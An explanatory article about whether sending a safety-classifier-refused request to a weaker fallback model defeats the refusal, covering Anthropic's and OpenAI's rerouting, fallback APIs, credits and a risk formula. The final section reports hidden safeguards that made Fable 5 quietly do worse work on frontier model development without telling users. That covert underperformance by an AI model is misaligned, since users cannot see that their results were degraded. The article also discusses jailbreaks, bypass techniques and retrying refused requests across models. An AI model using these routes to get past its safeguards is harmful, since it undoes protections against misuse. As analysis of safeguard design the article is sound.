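# Whether sending a refused AI request to another model defeats the refusal

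## Safety classifiers, refusals and rerouting

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model that Anthropic, an American AI company, released to the public in June 2026. A separate AI system screens everything Fable 5 reads. If a user asks for help with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, this system will probably stop the request. An older and less capable Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, then receives the same request in the same conversation, and the user sees a notice that the model has switched. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives exploits, malware and attack tooling as typical causes of a switch.

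Rerouting means sending a request, automatically or by hand, to another model after a safety system has stopped it on the first. The model the user asked for is the primary model, and the one that receives the rerouted request is the fallback model. OpenAI has rerouted some cybersecurity requests in its coding tool Codex since February 2026.

*Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic guide for developers, advises that they can usually get an answer to a refused request by sending it to another Claude model. Whether this defeats the refusal depends a good deal on what the refusal meant. Letting another model try would be odd if the request was too dangerous to answer, but a refusal often means less than that.

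### What a safety classifier does

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the model that talks to the user, that screens inputs or outputs and can stop the model from answering. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the classifiers on Fable 5 as smaller AI systems that look for both requests in restricted areas and harmful outputs. On Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, they cover four areas: offensive cybersecurity, a large part of biology and chemistry, a narrow set of tasks in building advanced language models, and distillation, which means collecting one model's answers to train another. They also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

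A classifier refusal differs from the more familiar kind, in which a model that developers have trained to decline certain requests does so in ordinary text. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, the model's own refusal reaches a developer's software as a standard text response, while a classifier refusal arrives with a machine-readable code that marks it as one. The code makes rerouting practical because software can act on it immediately, whereas it would have to guess whether a text response was a refusal.

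A classifier refusal also doesn't show what the primary model would have done. A classifier can block a prompt before it reaches Fable 5 or cut off an answer halfway. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes only the first case, but Anthropic has billing rules for blocks that come after the model has started to respond. In either case, Fable 5 might have declined if the classifier had left the request alone.

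OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes using both refusal training and classifiers. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials. Only the classifiers trigger rerouting, and they do so by looking for suspicious activity and sending high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2.

Anthropic uses both rerouting and hard blocks, which are refusals after which the system tries no other model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models send risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but hard-block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Users can also switch off automatic rerouting, in which case the conversation pauses. Developers who use Anthropic's API get a plain refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

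### Uplift, dual use and false positives

The classifiers on Fable 5 are supposed to prevent uplift, which Anthropic defines in its launch post for the model as information or advice that helps malicious actors cause serious harm and that they could not have got from other sources. By this definition, dangerous-sounding text carries no uplift if a search engine would have turned up the same thing, and an answer that carried uplift last year may carry none today. Anthropic gives a search engine as its example of another source. Whether another AI model also counts matters to whether rerouting defeats the refusal, because a misuser could have opened the fallback model directly.

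An episode from the summer of 2026 shows that a classifier can block a request even when the answer would provide little uplift. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 shortly after launch, and when it restored access, it discussed a reported technique for bypassing the model's safeguards. The technique had produced, among other things, a demonstration of how to exploit one vulnerability. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.8 and models from other developers. It added that Fable 5's safeguards block some tasks as a precaution even though they are unlikely to be dangerous, and that this was one of them. Anthropic was explaining a lapse in its own product, so its account deserves some caution. If it is right, the classifier was blocking something that less capable models would have given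 to anyone who asked.

The main reason for blocking such requests is that much of this work is dual-use, meaning it can serve legitimate purposes or cause harm. OpenAI's examples are penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points), vulnerability research, large-scale scanning, malware analysis and threat intelligence. A defender and an attacker can type the same request, so a classifier that reads it has limited means of telling them apart.

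A safety classifier will make mistakes, and the provider has to choose which kind it makes more often. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier stops. Loosening the classifier reduces false positives but, other things being equal, lets more harmful requests through. For the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic openly chose strict classifiers that would stop some probably harmless requests, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones would pass. In biology and chemistry, it made little attempt to separate harmful requests from harmless ones and sent most requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers all use and is a poor guide to how often a working biologist will see one.

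Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. These figures are Anthropic's own, from early testing, and do not show how many of the eliminated blocks had been mistakes.

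This weakens the premise of the puzzle, because some of the requests that reach Opus 4.8 were safe enough to answer and only resembled requests that might not be. Nobody outside the companies can say how large that share is.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful tasks, which makes it far more valuable to an attacker than a trick that works once. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible. It says it aims to make any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough that it can catch the attacker before the method spreads. This defence depends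 on how many attempts an attacker gets and how much each one costs, so sending refused requests to a second model might weaken it.

### The models

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two names most easily confused, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, with the classifiers in place. Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted, an arrangement known as trusted access. When a classifier on Fable 5 stops a request, the underlying model still has the ability to answer it, and Anthropic supplies that ability to selected customers through Mythos 5.

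The Opus models are a less capable line that anyone can use. They serve both as primary models and as models that receive rerouted requests. Opus 5.5, for example, is a primary model for its own users, and its classifiers send some of those users' requests to older Opus models.

OpenAI reroutes some requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for matching safeguards to dangerous abilities. Users can keep using the stronger model by verifying their identity through OpenAI's own trusted-access programme.

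Both companies have since released newer models. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one model with two sets of safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is the current public version, and Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's newer models include GPT-6 Astra. The table shows where a stopped request goes in each documented arrangement.

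| Primary model | Fallback for cybersecurity | Fallback for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 | Outside the scheme |

Anthropic still reroutes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, even though the models rerouting them have improved and two newer Opus models are available. Sending the requests to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 would make little sense, since both have their own classifiers that reroute exploit requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, so a rerouted request may still fail there. For biology requests, Anthropic moved the fallback up to Opus 5, which it judges less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry it most.

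### Two answers to the puzzle

Anthropic's answer is that the refusal restricts access to a particular model's abilities rather than putting a topic off limits. The company describes the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 as a way to block "Mythos-level capabilities", and says that Opus 5, the biology fallback, cannot give a malicious user as much help as Fable 5 could. The effect of rerouting therefore depends on the capability gap between the primary and fallback models on the kind of task the classifier stopped. If the gap is wide, a misuser loses the part of the answer that only the stronger model could supply. Anyone could already get the rest by using the weaker model directly, so a hard block would take nothing more from a determined misuser and would leave a student or network defender without an answer.

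Press coverage has sometimes overstated this. At launch, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* stated that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's own claim is more modest, as it must be, because the company also tells users that Opus will give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests of this kind. The argument can still hold if the fallback model succeeds at some of the requests it receives, provided that its help adds little to what a misuser could already do.

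Anthropic's best-known launch result does not show whether that condition holds. The company reported that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. But it ran that test with the fallback switched off, so the result measures only what the classifiers stop Fable 5 from doing. In the ordinary product, users also get whatever Opus 4.8 produces after a block.

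The opposing argument is that the classifier picks out the requests that look most like misuse, and rerouting gives those requests another attempt on a model with different training and weak points. Someone seeking to misuse a model can fail against one set of safeguards and still succeed against the other. Rerouting may also lead people who see refused requests answered a moment later, and developers who write software to retry them, to treat refusals as negotiable. They may then do the same where the second model is no weaker than the first.

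No well-known critic seems to have made this case in full. The closest is the software blogger paddo (2026), whose post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* objects that the riskiest-looking traffic goes to the least robust model. The post quotes Anthropic's own technical report on Fable 5.1, which found that the model with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. This is a real drawback, and Anthropic has the least reason of any company to exaggerate it. But paddo is concerned largely with attackers who hijack an AI system by planting instructions in what it reads, and grants that the heavy use of fallback on hostile cybersecurity tasks is deliberate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long and often critical review of the newest release, mentions the fallback to Opus 4.8 in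 a single sentence before moving on to a different complaint. No one seems to have argued the worry about habit in particular, though it may still be a good argument.

The first answer depends on the fallback model being weaker at the task. Anthropic and OpenAI can ensure this in their own products, where they choose the fallback. But a developer who uses a gateway, software that sits between an application and several providers' models, can choose any model. That could be an equally capable model from another company, or an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run it and remove its safeguards. In those cases the capability gap may be small or absent, which would make the first answer much less convincing.

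## How a refused request reaches a second model

Suppose a security firm's program sends questions to Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, the interface other software uses to reach the company's models. One question asks for a working exploit, and a classifier blocks it. Anthropic's server still returns the status code 200, which web servers use for requests that succeeded, rather than an error code. Only a field inside the reply marks it as a refusal.

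Anthropic warns developers that, with this design, monitoring that counts error codes does not detect refusals. Companies often rely on such monitoring, and one that has not prepared for refusals may notice only that some answers come back empty.

### One request, start to finish

The refusal normally includes a category, naming the policy area the classifier covers, and a short explanation for people to read. The five categories are cybersecurity, biology, the development of frontier (the most advanced) language models, reasoning extraction and general harms. Reasoning extraction means getting the model to write out its internal reasoning, which a competitor could use for distillation. General harms covers other parts of Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic leaves the category empty for refusals that fit none of the five.

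The category for the exploit request is cybersecurity. If the firm has turned on the simplest form of fallback, Anthropic's servers look up the model Anthropic recommends for cybersecurity refusals on Fable 5, which is Opus 4.8, and run the same request there. The firm's program sends only one request and gets one reply, but the wait is somewhat longer because the request goes to Fable 5 first.

The reply names Opus 4.8 as the model that answered. A marker at the start of the content shows that the request moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 after a cybersecurity refusal, and a usage log lists both attempts. In Anthropic's own apps, users see this information as a notice and a label on the answer. But the firm builds its own interface, so it decides what its users see.

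If Opus 4.8 also refuses the request, the firm receives that refusal unless it has listed further models to try. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded, the firm receives the original refusal from Fable 5 and the name of a model it could try directly.

The servers automatically send a request to a second model only if a classifier refuses it. If Fable 5 itself declines, the servers treat its reply as the answer and deliver it. However, the classifier may refuse a request before Fable 5 can decline it.

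### Who sends the retry

Anthropic's servers, the developer's software or the user can retry a refused request on another model. The difference matters mostly because it determines who picks the fallback model.

With server-side fallback, a developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three models for the servers to try in order. If Anthropic chooses, it can change its recommendations without the developer rewriting anything. Anthropic does not publish these recommendations as a list for each model, so a developer has to read the reply to find out which model handled a request. Developers who name their own models must choose from a set that Anthropic permits for the primary model. Server-side fallback is still in beta. It works on Anthropic's own API and on a version of Claude that Anthropic manages on Google Cloud, but it does not support Claude Haiku 5.5 or requests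 sent in large batches.

Developers can also have their own software send the retry, which works on any platform that offers Claude. Anthropic supplies ready-made code that detects refusals and resends each refused request to the next model on the developer's list. Developers can also write this code themselves by checking the reply for the refusal marker, sending the same request to another model, and keeping the rest of the conversation on that model. Because a handwritten retry is simply a new request, the developer can send it to any model, including one that Anthropic doesn't recommend or didn't make. A gateway can do the same job for every application behind it.

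Much of Anthropic's advice to developers is about catching every refusal. An AI agent that hands parts of a job to other agents can run into several refusals in a single turn, and its fallback setting does not carry over to the other agents' calls. Anthropic therefore tells developers to configure fallback on every route a request can take, and it calls a request without fallback "unprotected", meaning that a refusal could interrupt the answer. The word is odd in the documentation of a safety feature, and it suggests that Anthropic wrote the guide for legitimate customers and expects most of the refused requests it discusses to come from them.

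When automatic switching is off in one of Anthropic's apps, the user sends the retry. The conversation pauses, and the user can either edit the message and try again on the same model or send it unchanged to a less capable one. Turning the setting off therefore affects how easily the user can reach Opus 4.8 much more than whether they can reach it. A user who has already been switched can return to the primary model, but the original request stays in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again.

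### What happens by default

Automatic switching is on from the first time a user selects a Fable model, Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's apps. These include the web, mobile and desktop versions of Claude, the coding tool Claude Code, and the version that works inside Microsoft 365. Users can turn it off with one setting. After a switch, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back.

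On the API, the default is the reverse, and developers have to opt in. Until they do, a request that a classifier refuses goes no further unless they or their users try again. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that a company that has tested its product on one model may not want another model answering its customers. Anthropic does mention developers who want to pin a fallback that they have already approved for their application.

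Whether an exploit request is retried can therefore depend on where somebody typed it. When a model refuses such a request, Claude Code automatically retries it, but a program whose developer never set up fallback returns only the refusal, even if the model and the wording are the same.

### Where each kind of request goes

Anthropic describes the destinations on several pages, which are not fully consistent. The table draws on its developer guide as of 24 November 2026, its help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 as of 6 November, and its help page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as of 16 October. Where these conflict, the table uses the newest page.

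| Category of refusal | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model, version not stated | Opus 5 | Classifier not in use |
| Reasoning extraction | Refusal stands | Refusal stands | Refusal stands |
| General harms | Not published | Not published | Not published |

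The developer guide does not mention Fable 5.2, which uses the same fallback models as Fable 5.1 for cybersecurity and biology. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also have classifiers, but Anthropic has published less about where their refused requests go.

In biology, the choice of fallback model closely follows Anthropic's view of each model. Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to those on the older Opus 4.8, so its biology requests don't need to fall back to a model with looser classifiers. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be more capable in biology and gave it classifiers like those on Fable 5. A dual-use question about virology or toxicology therefore falls back from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5.

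Anthropic's pages conflict on whether a request refused for reasoning extraction can fall back to another model. The October help page for the Fable models lists distillation attempts among the requests that may fall back to an Opus model, but that wording may be out of date. The newer developer guide lists no recommended fallback for reasoning extraction, and the Opus help page describes an outright block. These refusals usually happen because a developer's instruction asks the model to fill in a "reasoning" field or a scratchpad before it answers. Anthropic tells developers to change the instruction instead of retrying.

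The hard block on reasoning extraction may not keep a request from reaching a second model when a developer names the fallback models. Anthropic describes the servers as moving to the next model on the list whenever the previous one refuses, and it mentions no exception for reasoning extraction. Even if such a request did go through, it would matter little, because the block on Fable 5 exists to keep Fable 5's reasoning private, and Opus 4.8 can write out only its own.

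In this documentation, Anthropic doesn't say where requests flagged for general harms are sent. It says only that, depending on the category, a flagged request may be sent to a less capable model or not be passed on at all.

### Why Anthropic refunds part of the cost

A language model has to process the whole conversation each time it answers. To save work, a provider can store the processed form of earlier messages in a prompt cache. The customer pays more to write to the cache than to read from it, so a long conversation becomes cheaper once the cache exists. Each model needs its own cache, so if a classifier on Fable 5 stops the fortieth message of a coding session, Opus 4.8 has no cache of the first thirty-nine, and the customer would have to pay to write them again.

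Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes how the company refunds this cost. The refusal includes a token, a string of characters that works like a voucher. The developer's software sends the token with the retry, and Anthropic then charges for the retry as if the conversation had used the fallback model from the start. Server-side fallback and the ready-made code do this automatically, so only developers who write their own retries have to handle the tokens.

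A token expires after five minutes and works only for the organisation that received the refusal. Everything that shapes the prompt must stay the same in the retry, although the developer may append whatever the refusing model had already written. The developer can also change the model's name and minor settings such as the maximum length of the answer. Anthropic must permit the new model as a fallback for the old one; for Sonnet 5.5, the only choice is its predecessor, Sonnet 5. Refusals from Haiku 5.5 and refusals in batches carry no credit. A developer who rewords the request or takes it to another company gets no refund on that attempt.

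After stopping a request as too risky, Anthropic helps pay for another try through a credit, whose stated purpose is only to spare customers from paying twice. The credit is arguably fair, because Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers on Fable 5 to stop some harmless requests, and customers would otherwise bear part of the cost of that caution. Anthropic probably has a commercial reason too. A customer who moves a long conversation to a rival's model has to pay for processing it again, and the credit makes Anthropic's own fallback model the cheaper choice. That also keeps the retry on a model with Anthropic's safeguards.

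The credit gives misusers no financial reason to go through Fable 5 first, because it lowers the price of the retry only to what they would have paid by using Opus 4.8 from the beginning. Anthropic also charges for some refusals even when they produce no output, partly to discourage attackers, and the credit does not refund those charges.

### How OpenAI's approach has changed

OpenAI was already moving conversations between models before this. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. A reasoning model works through a problem before answering, and OpenAI chose it because it expected more careful answers. Anthropic, by contrast, sends exploit requests to Opus 4.8 because that model is less capable.

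The rerouting in Codex, which began in February 2026, resembles Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which sorts the content into one of several classes. The classes include low-risk dual-use work, such as educational questions; high-risk dual-use work, such as complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning; and harmful actions, such as stealing credentials or producing working malware for use against somebody else's systems. OpenAI used the results to decide what to reroute and to track each account's risk over time.

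OpenAI at first restricted whole accounts. An affected account lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex, which its owner could regain by joining the trusted-access programme. A researcher whose legitimate scan set off the monitor might therefore have found ordinary programming questions going to GPT-5.2 as well. OpenAI acknowledged that joining the programme would not suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. As of June 2026, its documentation still described this as a plan. Anthropic's apps also leave a conversation on the weaker model after a fallback, but the user can switch back at once.

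OpenAI was also slower to tell users that their requests had been rerouted. When it first described the scheme, only an early test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice, and the company promised to add it to all versions within days. Some people may therefore have received answers from GPT-5.2 while believing they were using the stronger model.

Users of GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, switch models themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity safeguards on Sol, the strongest of the three, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. To reduce the inconvenience for harmless users, OpenAI added an option in ChatGPT and Codex to retry a prompt on a less capable model. In one form of this option, described in an OpenAI help article from June, a button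 may appear when an account is under additional safety checks, which can slow its requests. The button sends the same request to Luna, the fastest GPT-5.6 model, which does not use those checks. OpenAI promises in the article that Codex will not silently switch models through this control, and warns that changing models does not exempt anyone from the usage policies.

This option is more cautious than the February scheme in that users know they are changing models, because they press the button themselves. But it is less cautious in its choice of fallback model. OpenAI treats Luna as having High cybersecurity capability, the level that led it to start rerouting traffic away from GPT-5.3-Codex, while GPT-5.2 was below that level. Luna is weaker than Sol, and OpenAI still monitors its conversations for dangerous cybersecurity and biology content. Even so, it is harder to argue that a fallback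 model is too weak to matter when its developer places it in the same risk class as the primary model.

For GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, OpenAI describes blocking instead of rerouting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the monitor stops dangerous output, and that OpenAI trained Astra with stricter behaviour it can turn on for accounts it considers higher risk. Astra then refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work that it would normally do. Suspicious accounts therefore kept the same model with a narrower range of help, whereas in February they got a weaker model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, and it mentioned no fallback model for affected users.

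OpenAI's API follows different rules from Codex. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, as of 25 November 2026, covers the specialist models GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber and other API models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. If a customer's suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily suspend access to the model. Further requests then return an error code identifying the cybersecurity policy as the cause. The suspension can cover the customer's whole organisation. If the customer labels each end user's requests with a separate identifier, OpenAI can instead suspend only the user responsible, after a human review and warnings. OpenAI can also stop individual requests from organisations whose data it has agreed not to keep.

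OpenAI describes no rerouting in these API rules. But its error code, like Anthropic's refusal marker, is machine-readable, so a developer's software could detect it and send the request to another model that OpenAI had no part in choosing.

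## What a refusal is meant to withhold

Whether an answer from a second model undoes a refusal depends on why the provider refused. When a classifier on Claude Fable 5 blocks a request for an exploit, Anthropic is trying to keep one unusually strong model's abilities away from attackers. Classifiers also block requests for help with biological weapons, which Anthropic doesn't want any of its models to answer. A program that retries refused requests on a second model may treat both kinds alike, but an answer from that model does far more damage in the weapons case.

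### Four purposes

Most of the rerouting set up by Anthropic and OpenAI follows refusals that withhold one model's exceptional ability. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described a test that asked several AI models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing viruses that deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, beat specialised protein models without any specific training for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Sending a virology question to an Opus model instead defeats the refusal only to the extent that Opus has the same skill.

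Some refusals are meant to stop the user from getting a kind of content from any source, or at least from any source the provider controls. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, had long blocked a narrow set of bioweapons questions on its models before Fable 5. Even a poor answer from a weaker model defeats this kind of refusal, so the protection survives rerouting only if the fallback model blocks the same content.

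Fable 5 combines these two purposes in biology. Its classifiers block the narrow set of weapons questions and a much wider range of dual-use research around it, and the refusal carries the same category code for both. A developer's program therefore can't use the code to distinguish a question about drug design from one about a weapon before retrying it. The fallback model's own classifiers have to separate them. This works if the fallback is an Opus model that blocks the weapons questions, but it may fail if the program sends the question elsewhere.

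A refusal can also protect the developer's own model or its commercial terms. Blocking attempts to extract Fable 5's reasoning protects something only Fable 5 has, so an answer from Opus 4.8 doesn't reveal it. But Anthropic's terms also restrict using its models to develop competing ones, and help from any Claude model would defeat a refusal meant to enforce that rule.

Finally, a refusal can make misuse slow and detectable. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on such models be kept for 30 days, so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. It has since let some business customers use Fable 5.2 without that retention, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic has also increased the penalty for failed attempts. In June 2026, it didn't charge for a refusal that came before any output or count it against the customer's rate limit, the cap on how many requests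 an account can send. By November, every refusal counted against the limit, and Anthropic charged for those involving biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction.

A refusal still serves much of its purpose when a second Anthropic model answers the request, because Anthropic can see that a classifier on Fable 5 stopped it. If the retry goes to another company, each provider sees only its own part of the exchange. An attacker who spreads attempts across several companies is therefore harder to catch, whichever model finally answers.

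### The direct-access argument

The main defence of automatic rerouting is that it gives users no access they didn't already have. Anyone can select Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps or call it through the API, so a person who wants an exploit could have asked Opus 4.8 first and met the same safeguards. Rerouting saves that person from having to switch models manually. Anthropic's technical rules are consistent with this defence, since a developer can only name a fallback model that would have accepted the same request directly.

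This is a good argument about determined attackers, who will try every model they can find, but it is weaker for people who would have given up after the refusal. Someone who knows little about AI models may not realise that an older one has looser safeguards, but automatic switching sends their request to it anyway. In a program that runs unattended, the retry happens without anyone choosing it.

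If someone won't open a menu to switch models, that is some evidence that they won't carry out a cyberattack, but weaker evidence than it used to be. Anthropic says that Mythos-class models can perform several stages of an attack themselves, including reconnaissance and moving from one machine to others on a network. As weaker models acquire the same skills, a misuser needs less persistence.

The argument also fails if the user could not otherwise reach the fallback model. Opus 4.8 is public, but a company might route its customers' refused requests to a model on its own servers that no outsider can call. Trusted access can create a similar problem, because Anthropic offers vetted organisations a version of Opus 4.8 with fewer cybersecurity restrictions. If one of them built a public chatbot on the same account and used that version as the fallback, strangers who could not reach it directly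 would get answers that Anthropic had meant only for the vetted organisation. Nothing suggests that this has happened.

When a second model answers a refused request, the user also learns which model will help with such requests, because the notice in Anthropic's apps names it. A user who learns this about Opus 4.8 may go straight to it next time, or try a third model when Opus refuses. Neither company appears to have published figures on what users do after a switch, so the size of this effect is a guess.

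### How much risk rerouting adds

A simple formula combines these considerations. Suppose a classifier on the primary model has stopped a request from someone who intends harm. Let *p* be the chance that the fallback model's safeguards let the request through, *u* the uplift from the answer, and *a* the chance that this person would have tried the fallback model anyway if the provider had used a hard block.

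After a hard block, the person reaches the fallback model with probability *a*, so the expected uplift is *a* × *p* × *u*. With automatic rerouting, the request always reaches the fallback model, and the expected uplift is *p* × *u*. The difference is the risk that rerouting adds:

**added risk = (1 − *a*) × *p* × *u***

The direct-access argument amounts to the claim that *a* is close to 1. The table shows two cases with invented numbers, on a scale where a full answer from the primary model has an uplift of 100.

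| | Weak, well-guarded public fallback | Strong, loosely guarded fallback that few users would find |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of trying it anyway (*a*) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance of passing its safeguards (*p*) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Uplift of its answer (*u*) | 10 | 80 |
| Expected uplift after a hard block | 2.7 | 14.4 |
| Expected uplift with rerouting | 3 | 72 |
| Added risk | 0.3 | 57.6 |

In the first case, rerouting gives misusers 0.3% of the uplift that the primary model would have given. The provider would gain almost nothing from a hard block, because most misusers would have gone to the fallback model themselves and got little from it. In the second case, rerouting gives misusers more than half of the uplift that the refusal withheld. The added risk is 192 times as large as in the first case, although no single input differs by more than a factor of nine.

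The first case is roughly how Anthropic sees the step from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The second is closer to a company sending refused requests to a strong open-weight model on its own servers. Placing a real arrangement relative to these cases requires measuring *p* and *u*, and *a* may be impossible to measure well.

The fallback model can be unsafe even when the added risk is low. If *a* rose to 1 in the second case, the added risk would fall to zero, but the misuser would still expect an uplift of 72. The provider's mistake would then be offering such a model to the public, rather than rerouting the request.

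Uplift, *u*, has to compare the answer with every source of help except the fallback model. If the comparison included the fallback model, *u* would be zero by definition, and the formula would give zero whatever the model could do. The formula already accounts for direct access to that model through *a*.

The formula also leaves out several things that could make rerouting worse. A misuser can get the harmless-looking parts of a project from the stronger model and the refused part from the weaker one, and the combined result may be more useful than anything the weaker model could produce alone. An attacker can also learn from refusals which requests set off the classifier. And the formula works badly if rerouting teaches people to try other models, because *a* then goes up and the calculated risk of later reroutings goes down, even though more people are getting harmful answers.

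### Distillation

Distillation is a useful test case because Anthropic appears to have changed its mind about it. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects when other companies distill Claude without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

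Anthropic's motives are partly commercial, since rivals were copying its product. It also argues on safety grounds that a model trained on Claude's answers can acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards. When it launched Fable 5, the company worried about the spread of abilities close to the best available. Given that concern, sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 made sense, because a distiller trying to copy Fable 5 got answers from a weaker model.

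Anthropic's API now hard-blocks reasoning extraction requests by default on the Fable models, as well as on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The same block probably applies to the Fable models in the apps, despite the older wording on Anthropic's help page. Earlier, a billing guide from the launch period included reasoning extraction among the refusal categories that could help developers choose a fallback, and the June version of Anthropic's main developer guide listed the category without warning against retrying.

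Anthropic hasn't explained the change, and the formula doesn't clearly support it. Distillers who run thousands of accounts can call Opus 4.8 whenever they like, so *a* is close to 1 and rerouting gives them little they couldn't already get. But a few features of distillation make a hard block more attractive than it would be for exploits.

A slightly worse answer can still be decent training data, whereas an exploit that doesn't work may be useless to an attacker. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, points out that much distillation consists of using a model to process and refine existing data. Many companies' models can do this work, although one tends to be best. Anthropic's account of MiniMax supports both points. MiniMax had collected data on a large scale from an existing Claude model, but it moved nearly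 half its traffic to a new one within 24 hours of its release.

Distillation also depends on collecting many answers. Under the launch arrangement, a flagged request still produced an answer that a distiller could use. Now it produces no answer by default, and the distiller still pays for the request. Even if each blocked request matters little, the cost could add up over millions of them.

Legitimate users also have less need for a second model here. Most can stay on the model they wanted by rewording the instruction that triggered the classifier or asking for a short explanation instead. A penetration tester whose job is to write exploits can't avoid the refusal in either way.

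A second model that receives the first one's hidden reasoning could also expose it. Claude's reasoning reaches developers in encrypted form, and their software sends it back with each new message so the model can continue its work. A weaker model that could read this reasoning might be easier to trick into printing it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* lists existing defences that include limits on moving sessions or reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. Without such limits, an answer from the fallback model could defeat the purpose of the refusal.

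### Why frontier development requests still fall back

By contrast, Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards meant to make it less effective at helping to build advanced language models. It didn't send these requests to another model or refuse them openly. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage in Anthropic's technical report that disclosed the safeguards. Anthropic said it added them because recent models could speed up their own development and because its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

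*Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, lists altered prompts, adjustments to the model's internal activity and extra tuning of its parameters among the possible methods. Anthropic estimated that the restrictions affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

This design dealt with the problem of retries, because users who don't know that a safeguard has intervened have no refusal to prompt them to try another model. But they also can't tell that the work they receive is worse than it should be, and the reaction was fierce. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the policy "appalling". Anthropic reversed it within two days of the launch and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong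 tradeoff".

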